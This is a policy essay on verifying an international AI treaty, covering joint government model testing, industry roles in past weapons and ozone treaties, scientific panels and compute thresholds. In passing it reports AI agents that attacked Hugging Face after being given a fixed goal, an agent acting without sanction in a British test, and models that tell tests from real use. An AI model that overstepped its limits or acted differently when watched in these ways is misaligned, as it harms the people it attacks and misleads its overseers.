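The testers can have accidents too. The British institute reported unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during its tests of Claude Mythos 5's cyber abilities. The institutes also draw on a small pool of experts. METR, for example, partners with the British institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. Several governments may therefore appear to have checked a finding independently when they all relied on the same people or methods.

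### Joint tests between governments

Two capable testers can reach different conclusions about the same model. When the British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, each used its own set of hacking challenges. o1 solved 45% of the American institute's 40 challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model it tested, a difference of only four challenges. On the British institute's apprentice-level challenges, o1 solved 36%, compared with 46% for the best earlier model that institute tested.

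Companies have the same trouble comparing results. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that designing the test scenarios "involves an enormous number of degrees of freedom". Testers choose the wording, the tools, the number of attempts and what counts as success, and any of these choices can change the score.

Nine countries and the EU formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 to work on this problem. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not a member. The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

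For their first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They measured its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it added false information when answering from a document. The testers learned that small differences in method could change the results for the same model.

In the second exercise, which Singapore led, members tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They translated thousands of prompts to see whether safeguards against crime, privacy violations and other harms worked outside English. The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in other languages. Members also found that an AI system could not reliably mark the answers alone, so people who knew the language had to check them. A country that tested only in English could, in good faith, rate a model as safer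 than it is in its neighbours' languages.

The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The exercise aimed to improve testing methods rather than to rank the models. Testers had to read records of what the agents did, because an agent could fail due to a fault in the test environment rather than a lack of ability, or it could reach a safe result for the wrong reason.

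These exercises showed that governments can run a common test together, but that agreeing on the name of a test doesn't guarantee matching results. They did not test how a treaty would be enforced. In the first two, the members used models with published weights, so they didn't have to ask a developer for confidential access or agree on who could have it. None of the three measured whether a model could help to make biological weapons.

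Under a treaty, an ambiguous difference in test results could lead one government to accuse another. Suppose two governments' institutes each run 50 trials on the same model, and one sees no dangerous outcomes while the other sees three. Even if the institutes used identical methods and the model behaved consistently, all three outcomes would occur in one institute's trials by chance about a quarter of the time. If their methods differed, neither government could tell whether chance, better elicitation or a biased tester caused the difference.

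EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Two governments that want to compare results would need to agree in advance on the version of the model, the safeguards in place, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring rules. They would also need to keep records so that each could examine the other's failures. If the governments published every question, developers could train models to pass, so they would have to keep some questions secret and find a tester they both trusted to use them.

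## Giving companies a part in treaty negotiations

To agree on a common test, two governments need people who know how the models work, and most of those people work for developers. Companies can't sign the treaty, but states have often brought them into the talks. Makers of chemicals and refrigerants helped shape two successful treaties, and drug companies may have helped defeat a third.

### Six ways to take part

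| Role | What the company offers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Witness | Evidence and forecasts, on the record | The company chooses what to talk about, and nobody cross-examines it |
| Technical adviser | Knowledge of what is feasible, and how soon | It may call something impossible when it is only expensive |
| Host of a trial inspection | A real site where officials can find out which checks work | It may prepare one tidy site that is unlike the others |
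| Member of a national delegation | Immediate answers during the bargaining | It learns its government's fallback positions and speaks with the state's authority |
| Observer | Early notice of drafting mistakes | Large companies can attend every session, while small ones and most charities cannot |
| Lobbyist | A frank account of what the industry wants | It can press several governments at once, in private |

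A company can hold several of these roles at once. The roles differ mostly in how close the company gets to the decisions and how much outsiders can see. Witnesses have the least power. When Amodei, Altman and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, addressed the Security Council in September 2026, anyone could listen and the members were free to ignore them. An executive on a national delegation has more influence and is less visible to outsiders. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator in the ozone talks of the 1980s, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that company executives sat on some European delegations, and that Europe's position closely followed its industry's. In AI negotiations, a developer's employee on the American delegation might also see confidential material about rival developers.

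States can also exclude an industry from negotiations. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires its parties to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's commercial interests. Negotiators could manage without cigarette makers because doctors outside the industry already had the evidence on smoking. Much of the evidence on frontier AI exists only inside the companies, so governments that excluded them would know little about the systems under negotiation.

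### Chemical makers and the ban on chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans weapons that are often made from ordinary commercial chemicals. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint-pen ink and mustard gas. Verifying the ban therefore required inspecting private factories, and the companies feared that inspections would expose their manufacturing secrets.

Governments therefore tried out inspections before agreeing to any. A CBW Events catalogue lists a paper on a trial inspection in the chemical industry, which Australia submitted to the negotiators in Geneva in June 1986. By the end of 1989, more than a dozen countries had run their own trials, many of them at working plants. The trials showed companies what an inspector would ask for and helped diplomats identify which of their draft rules would not work in a factory.

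In September 1989 Australia invited governments and companies to a joint conference in Canberra. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reported that representatives of 95% of the world's chemical producers pledged their support for a chemical weapons treaty. Until then the large producers had disagreed about inspections. Australia's chief industry delegate called the pledge the first statement the global industry had ever made on anything. Its backers included Iran and Iraq, which had been accused of using chemical weapons against each other, and European industries linked to Libya's weapons effort.

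After the conference, Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans, assembled a small team in Geneva. Its scientific adviser, Mathews, drafted the lists of controlled chemicals, the procedure for revising them and the rules for checking industry, according to Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40*. In March 1992 Australia proposed a complete draft treaty, and the negotiators finished the convention that September.

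The Canberra conference deserves only part of the credit for the Chemical Weapons Convention. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide Thomas Bernauer wrote during the talks, describes 1989 as a year of rapid progress, underscored by that conference and an earlier one in Paris. Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke, noted in a statement in his government's PM Transcripts that the United States and the Soviet Union had also just agreed to exchange data and try out verification on each other. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush dropped a plan to keep a small American stockpile after the treaty took effect. Industry's support could not have produced these decisions, though its opposition might have made them useless.

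In return, the companies got protection for their confidential information. Under the convention's confidentiality annex, inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the job. *Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in Australia*, an account from about 2001 by Australia's foreign ministry, found that inspectors had been able to do their work while officials protected confidential information, though the ministry was describing a system that its own government ran. The convention also restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that stay outside it. In 1997 the American chemical industry's trade association lobbied the Senate to ratify, warning that its members could otherwise lose about $600 million a year in exports.

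A similar conference for AI could be much smaller. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91% of all notable models. A conference without Chinese developers would leave out the producers of about a third of these models. Including them seems feasible, since the Australian conference brought together much less friendly parties.

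The convention's lists of chemicals would be harder to adapt to AI. Governments can list the ingredients of nerve gas, but nobody can list the capabilities of models that don't yet exist, and a general-purpose model that helps chemists make medicines can also help them make poison. The parties have also been slow to revise the lists, first changing them in 2019, 22 years after the convention took effect.

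The convention does not cover AI developers either. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, notes that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the convention for 193 member states, wants AI companies to work with it but cannot compel them to share their test results. Anthropic and OpenAI have hired their own chemical weapons specialists, whom Sofi compares to treaty inspectors who answer to a chief executive instead of to governments. The comparison is a little unfair, since these specialists test a product rather than enforce a ban, but it does show that expertise is moving to the companies. Sofi would require developers to submit their tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to an outside body with the expertise to judge them.

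### Refrigerant producers and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, spent much of the next decade disputing the case for regulation. Around 1980, when new American rules began to seem unlikely, the company largely stopped looking for substitutes.

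In 1986 DuPont changed its position and supported international limits on CFCs. It indicated that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. This was among the most useful facts in the negotiation, and only the producers could supply it. In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s.

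DuPont's next change of position came faster. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three US senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a NASA-led assessment, to which a DuPont scientist had contributed, found that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

In a 1997 study of DuPont's strategy, James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued that the company had also expected to profit from a ban. CFCs earned thin profits, DuPont was well placed to sell the substitutes, and a treaty would bind European competitors that might otherwise have kept selling CFCs. Because the evidence and the profit motive both favored a ban, it is hard to say how much either would have achieved alone.

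The protocol also gave company experts a permanent role. Article 6 requires the parties to have expert panels review the controls at least every four years. Many members of the technology panel came from industry, including companies that used CFCs as well as those that made them. Edward Parson's 2003 history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* gives these panels much of the credit for the treaty's success. If one engineer claimed that circuit boards could not be cleaned without CFCs, another engineer on the panel might work for a company that had just done it. The original protocol had required only that the main CFCs be cut by half, but in November 1992 the parties agreed to end their production in industrial countries by 1996.

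But the producers said the most about the solutions they could sell. Many of the early substitutes were HCFCs, which also damaged the ozone layer, though less severely. Others were HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties later had to agree on controls for both.

AI negotiators probably can't reproduce DuPont's change of position, though it is the part of this history they would most like to repeat. DuPont could replace one product with another, while a developer that agrees not to build a more powerful model has nothing to sell in its place. A developer might still accept a duty to test models if its competitors had the same duty. Another difference is that scientists can measure the ozone layer with satellites and ground instruments, without DuPont's permission. The panels would be easier to copy for AI, because rival developers can catch each other's exaggerations. Their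 four-year timetable would need to be shorter, since ChatGPT was only a few days old four years before December 2026.

### Seismologists and the nuclear test ban

Companies had little to do with the nuclear test ban, but its history suggests that experts can settle some technical questions before diplomats start negotiating. In July and August 1958, specialists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could detect secret nuclear tests. James Fisk, a vice president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, led the Western side. The experts agreed on a network of about 170 listening posts on land and ten ships, which they thought could identify most explosions of five kilotons or more. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to open negotiations on a ban.

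The agreement on underground tests rested mainly on data from a single explosion in Nevada. Further American tests that autumn produced weaker signals than the experts had expected, so the network would have been unable to distinguish many more explosions from earthquakes. When the United States presented the new data in January 1959, the Soviet Union suspected a trick and refused to reopen a question the experts had supposedly settled. The treaty of 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground.

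A longer effort began in 1976, when the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Its members designed a system for sharing seismic data between countries without waiting for a political decision to ban tests. They tried it out in worldwide exercises in 1984, 1991 and 1995, improving it each time. When governments negotiated a comprehensive ban between 1994 and 1996, much of the monitoring system already existed in prototype. The treaty has not entered into force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

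The joint tests that AI institutes have run since 2024 look like an early version of these exercises. The largest difference is that the AI network does not include China, whereas Soviet and American scientists worked together in the Group of Scientific Experts through some of the worst years of the Cold War. The seismologists also had 20 years, and the physics of earthquakes did not change in that time. An AI group would have to keep changing its tests, and its members would depend on companies for access to the newest models.

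### Drug companies and the failed biological protocol

From 1995 to 2001, negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Their draft would have required states to declare certain laboratories and factories and to accept visits to some of them. PhRMA, the trade association of the large American drug companies, could accept investigations of specific suspicions under strict conditions but opposed routine visits. A company might spend hundreds of millions of dollars developing a microbe that produces a drug, and a visitor could carry the microbe away in a tiny sample. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft in July 2001, saying that it would not improve verification and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

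Observers still dispute how much the industry's objections mattered. American negotiators had resisted the same visits that PhRMA opposed, which suggests that the industry influenced them. But the government also had secret biodefence projects, which the *New York Times* revealed in September 2001. They included a small germ factory built from commercial parts, and might have been awkward to explain to visitors. Jez Littlewood's history of the talks, *A Failed Revolution* (2005), also describes deep disagreements among other states, so the draft might have failed even with American support.

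Not everyone in the industry agreed with the trade association. In 2001, Amy Smithson of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, convened industry specialists to examine the draft. They thought its inspections were too weak to catch a determined cheat, but that effective ones were feasible. The industry's objections probably gave the government a respectable reason for a decision it had other grounds to make. They also meant that no powerful business group would lobby the Senate for the protocol, whereas chemical makers had lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

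AI developers are closer to the drug companies than to the chemical makers in their need for secrecy. A stolen copy of a model's weights can be worth as much as the original, and nobody can get it back. Negotiators can still learn from the failure with the drug industry, which was offered inspections and little else. AI companies might accept intrusive checks more readily if many governments recognised the same test results, so that a developer did not have to satisfy California, Brussels and Beijing separately. It would also help to ask the companies' engineers what is possible, and not only their government-relations staff.

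### What companies gain from their own warnings

Unlike DuPont, which lost sales by admitting that its product was harmful, an AI company may gain sales by warning of danger, because a model powerful enough to frighten a government also sounds useful to customers.

ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), a story by the Associated Press, examined what the two companies stood to gain from their warnings that September. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the AP that the companies appeared to want public favour and to set the terms of their own safety rules, while both were looking for investors. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of existential risk drew attention away from existing dangers, such as the military use of AI to kill people.

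An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's Liz Bourgeois said that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves" and pointed to OpenAI's recent pause in training its most advanced models. OpenAI's reply is the better one, because the company had to give something up to pause. Shoker's point about military AI is strong, but the Security Council did spend much of its September meeting on an attack that had already happened.

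Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, believes that Amodei's concern is sincere but comes second to his business. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require competitors to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. He also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent, since they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic if its staff earn five times as much as they do. Karpf expects companies to capture any monitors who lack the legal powers of bank supervisors.

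Karpf is right that Anthropic would gain from such rules, and anyone who designs an inspectorate needs to address his worry about salaries. He is less convincing when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In June, Amodei asked for a law that would let the government block the release of Anthropic's own models. The criticism fits Amodei's September proposal better, because developers would agree on standards among themselves before governments had to act.

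Delangue had warned the Security Council against leaving AI to a few companies and countries, and costly safety rules could have that effect. Roytburg points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell closed models, have proposed the kind of testing and verification requirements that a few well-funded companies could meet most easily. A compliance cost of $10 million a year would be 0.05% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion and 10% for one with sales of $100 million.

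Governments can reduce that burden by exempting small companies, as the American state laws partly do, and Amodei's proposed tests would cover only the largest models. But a size exemption does not solve the problem for open models, because a developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw them or see how people use them. Even a rich developer could not keep a promise to maintain safeguards on such a model. The UN panel concluded that developers of open-weight models have almost no ability to limit misuse, and that developers of closed models have the most, though still not enough. That finding supports the closed developers on this point. Delangue has an interest too, because Hugging Face's business depends on open models.

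An interested party can still be right. Its warnings just carry less information. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular danger is real. A company that benefits from alarm would warn about it 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the warning raises the official's estimate to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%.

A tester with nothing to gain might give a warning 80% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. That warning would raise an official's estimate that the danger is real from 20% to 67%. The figures are invented, but they show why an official should neither dismiss a company's warning nor base a negotiating position on it.

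### Panels between the companies and the negotiators

Governments have set up two scientific bodies that could turn company evidence into something diplomats can use, but neither can compel a company to provide data.

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and its second edition came out in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations advised the independent writing team. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. The report draws on existing research, including what companies publish about their own models. Eighteen companies reviewed the draft, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and the writers decided which comments to accept. No leading Chinese developer was listed as a reviewer, so the drafts had much less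 scrutiny from China, one of the two countries that matter most.

The report makes no policy recommendations. It found that pre-release testing had become less reliable because more models could distinguish tests from real use. It also noted that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. A negotiator would want to cite this last finding, but it comes from the companies' own tests.

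The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from any government. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund have helped fund its work. The members first met in March 2026 and produced a preliminary report by July. They found that government experts mostly receive "the testing data that developers choose to share", and that without independent assessment, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. The panel also depends on what developers choose to share.

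Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, examined the design of the UN's AI panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel but widely agreed that it should be independent of technology companies. Four of its 40 members nonetheless work mainly for large American technology firms. The founding resolution also left the panel's working procedures undefined. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years over each cycle of reports, and governments review the drafts and approve the summaries. That process is far too slow for AI, but it makes the findings hard for governments to disown.

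The AI panel also issues short briefs, which Oweke says get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, was published two days before the September Security Council meeting and examined the Hugging Face attack. It drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR and wider research. The brief set out options instead of recommendations and did not estimate the likelihood of a severe loss of control. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the panel said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been overlooked, but the more serious concern was training methods that can lead agents to adopt their own goals.

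Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reject that emphasis in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, because the company gave them a fixed goal, took away the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few limits. They want to hold the company liable, and think that talk of cheating agents advertises the models. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had already complained that the July report's definition of AI leaves out the people who design it.

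If the attack happened because one company was careless, American courts and regulators can deal with it. If it happened because of a training method that every frontier developer uses, Chinese and European developers may have the same problem, and the case for an international agreement is much stronger. Both could be true, since the training may have made the agents dangerous and better security might still have contained them. To find out, an investigator would need records from better-run companies showing whether similar training produces similar behaviour, and those records are private.

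The panel presents its annual findings to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and other groups discuss AI. The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027, according to the UN's page for the *Preliminary Report*. It gathers only the company data that participants offer, and it produces a summary by the co-chairs rather than a negotiated agreement. It gives countries without AI developers a chance to question the evidence, which few other meetings do. However, the General Assembly limited both the panel and the dialogue to non-military matters, so neither can examine the military uses of AI that worry Shoker, or what states themselves might do with AI and biological weapons.

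### Making company evidence usable

Anyone who advises negotiators should declare their employer, their shares and options in AI companies, their research funding and any job offers they are considering. Declaring job offers addresses Karpf's worry about evaluators who hope to join the company they are checking. In 2012 the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted rules requiring members of its technology panel to disclose their interests. Disclosure works best with a rule about when advisers must step aside. An OpenAI engineer could explain to a delegation how a training run works, but should not help draft the delegation's conclusions about the Hugging Face attack.

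Negotiators should also look for several sources for each claim, and check where each source got its data. When the UN panel wrote that assurance depends on developers' goodwill, it cited the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the panel, and two other panel members were senior advisers to the report. The two documents therefore count as little more than one source on that point. The evidence on the Hugging Face attack is better because it comes from OpenAI, which made the agents; Hugging Face, which they attacked; and METR, which belonged to neither company. If their accounts agree, one company's interests are unlikely to be the reason.

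Finally, experts who disagree with a finding should be able to publish their reasons beside it. The Montreal Protocol's technology panel has to reflect minority views in its reports. The UN panel's July report represents a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full, but readers cannot see who doubted which finding. Foreign ministries could use those details, since a danger that 38 experts accept is a better basis for a treaty than one on which they are evenly split. Companies should also be free to attach signed objections, provided they publish the data behind them. Soviet diplomats might have found the next set of data easier to accept if the report that scientists agreed on in Geneva in 1958 had shown prominently how much depended on a single explosion in Nevada.

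## Turning evaluation results into treaty terms

After experts agree on a finding, diplomats still have to turn it into obligations specific enough to tell whether a state has met them. For example, evaluators might find that a model gives novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Diplomats would then have to decide what a government must do in response, and how other governments could verify that it had done so.

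### From a finding to a clause

A drafter has five decisions to make. For biological weapons, they might go like this:

1. Name the harm: people without specialist training use a model to make a dangerous pathogen.
2. Choose something measurable that tracks the harm. Nobody can run the real experiment, so testers could count how many novices complete a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills, with and without the model.
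3. Set the threshold: novices succeed at least twice as often with the model.
4. State the duty: the developer's government must stop anyone from publishing the model's weights, and must make the developer keep safeguards on it.
5. Provide for revision: experts review the task every year, in case it has become a poor guide to the real one.

The second decision is usually the hardest. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's warning that a model may answer biology questions correctly and still be little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Righetti suggests starting with a result that would convince policymakers and the public, then working back to a test that could produce it, such as a randomised trial with non-experts.

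Such trials are slow. If 20% of novices succeed without the model and 40% with it, a trial needs about 160 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the figures are 5% and 10%, it needs about 870. The developer might release a new model before the results are in, so the clause should also specify whether a finding about one model applies to its successors.

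A treaty also has to specify who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear. Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who wrote an early draft treaty on AI, want developers to show that it is safe, as companies in other high-risk industries must, though they accept that nobody can yet do this fully. A model that has passed 50 independent trials could still behave dangerously in up to 6% of cases. Its developer could proceed if inspectors had to prove danger, but would need about 250 more successful trials if it had to prove that the rate was below 1%.

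### Compute, ability or use

A treaty can impose duties based on the compute used to build a model, the capabilities it shows in tests, or particular uses and behaviours.

| Trigger | Precision | Ease of checking | Closeness to the danger | When it can apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | High, once the treaty says what to count | Fairly easy for large runs, with access to chips and records | Loose | Before training |
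| Tested ability | Moderate, because scores depend on the method | Hard, because it takes skilled testers and access to the model | Close | Once some version of the model exists |
| Forbidden use or behaviour | Often low | Hard, because the people responsible may hide it | Closest | Usually after the event |

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), relies mainly on limiting compute. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, while officials can know the compute in advance. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models, although this pattern could change. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, therefore call a compute threshold an "initial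 filter" for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

A numerical limit in a treaty prevents some disputes over wording, but governments can still disagree about how to measure compliance. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the American government said that Soviet tests had probably exceeded the limit, while some seismologists thought it was misreading the signals. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two governments had agreed on better ways to measure explosions.

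Rules about use and behaviour are easier to explain to the public. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives three examples of red lines for AI systems: copying themselves without permission, breaking into computer systems, and helping people develop weapons of mass destruction. The second would have covered the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI's models would have broken it before anyone could apply it.

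Some red lines are ability thresholds. At a meeting in Beijing in 2024, Chinese and Western scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) agreed that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. To apply that rule, a government has to decide which test shows the ability and how much damage counts as serious. The group's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* called for better methods of measurement. It also proposed enforcing the lines by giving a country's companies access to global markets only if an international audit found that the country's regulations met the common standard.

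### How a fixed compute threshold wears out

Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Running the text through the model accounts for about two of them, and working out how to adjust the parameters accounts for the other four. Counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP,

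training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A much larger model with 4 × 10^11 parameters and 4 × 10^13 tokens would need

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is 4% below a threshold of 10^26, and a developer might choose those sizes for exactly that reason.

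The formula is only an approximation, so a treaty should count the operations actually performed. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. With the smaller number, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for its 14.8 trillion training tokens, close to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. The larger number would give 18 times as much. Chips can also do faster, less precise arithmetic, and a developer might argue that those operations should count for less. MIRI's draft counts the raw total or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

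Researchers also disagree about whether a treaty should count computing done after the main training run. Developers now use a great deal of computing at that stage to improve a model's reasoning, and a finished model can often do better on a hard problem if it has more computing time. A treaty that counted only the main run would leave out both uses.

Even a careful definition won't keep a fixed threshold up to date. Assume that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. The model in the example would then become steadily easier to build:

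| Years after the treaty | Compute for the same ability | A 10^26 threshold as a multiple of that |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 × 10^25 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9.4 |
| 3 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 28 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 84 |

After two years, a developer could match the original model with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It could also use nearly nine times that much and build a far more capable model without crossing the threshold. To keep the same limit on capability, the parties would have to lower the threshold to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

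A fixed threshold can also become too strict, because as chips get cheaper, more companies will cross it with models that are no longer near the frontier. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, whose data end in 2023. Their uncertainty range is from just under twofold to just over fivefold a year. After two years, the model in the example would need 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP at the twofold rate but only 3.8 × 10^24 at the fivefold rate. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about fourfold. Later that year, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured gain appeared only at large scale, and that progress for small models had been far slower. If they are right, a low threshold would become outdated more slowly than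 a high one.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast by October 2026 suggests the older figures may now be too low. The estimate can't replace those figures, because models also improve when a company buys more chips. Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. With only an annual review, a jump of that size could go unnoticed for months.

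### What the drafts ask for

Proposed treaty thresholds vary widely. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, suggested 10^21 FLOP, while the campaign group PauseAI suggested 10^25. The American state laws start at 10^26, which is 100,000 times the lowest proposal. The numbers differ partly because the state laws use them to determine who must report, while several of the treaty drafts use them to determine what to forbid.

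Scher and colleagues propose two main thresholds for training compute. Developers could train freely below 10^22 FLOP, would need permission between 10^22 and 10^24, and could not train above 10^24. The ban would start at 10^23 for further training of models that existed before the agreement. People could keep using DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but nobody could train another model on that scale. The draft allows exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

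To get permission, a developer would have to provide all its training code and data, and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list and would have to hand over copies of the model on request. A technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities or behaviour.

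An American company would probably hate to let a Chinese official read its training code. The draft limits the exposure by forbidding inspectors to take data away, and the permitted models would be well behind today's frontier. But the company would still reveal methods that could help a rival if the agreement collapsed.

The draft also bans research into more efficient methods, a ban its authors call controversial and normally a bad idea. They included it because such methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If that compute kept falling threefold a year, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need 10^22 in just over four years, and a developer could then train it without telling anyone.

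*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier text, would share power more widely. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty would create an agency with a 15-member council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Most decisions would need a simple majority. In the newer draft, the council initially consists of the United States and China, and both must agree. Washington and Beijing seem more likely to accept the newer version, but it would give a country such as Pakistan less say over rules that governed its own access to chips.

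The vetoes in the newer draft may also weaken it. Either council member can overrule the technical body, and the current wording seems to let a member overrule even an order to pause a training run on its own territory. Each country could therefore stop the other's training before it started, but might not be able to stop it afterwards.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, suggested the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in late 2024 in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, and Scholefield and colleagues developed it the following year. They leave the compute threshold to government AI safety institutes, which would test every model above it at intervals during development. Developers would have to give the institutes access to a model's inner workings and might have to present a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low. Accredited private auditors would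 check developers' security and management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the developer's government would have to make sure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models too.

More than 200 prominent people launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, asking governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The call does not offer a treaty text. According to an encyclopedia article, *Global call for AI red lines*, the letter does not insist on particular lines but suggests examples, including bans on autonomous weapons and on AI systems that copy themselves. A news summary, *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance*, also lists AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, and systems that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of them.

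| Draft | What triggers a duty | Who decides | What developers supply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP; worrying results during a monitored run | American and Chinese inspectors, and a technical body that either country can overrule | Code, data, compute estimate, copies of the model | Get approval, or do not train |
| If Anyone Builds It | Compute limits that test results can change | An agency under a 15-state council | Models for testing | Stay within the limits |
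| Scholefield and colleagues | A compute level still to be set, then unacceptable risk | AI safety institutes | Access to the model's inner workings, audits, perhaps a safety case | Accept testing, then pause if necessary |
| Red-lines campaign | Forbidden uses and behaviours, not yet agreed | Governments, with an independent body to carry out the agreement | Not settled | Do not cross the line |

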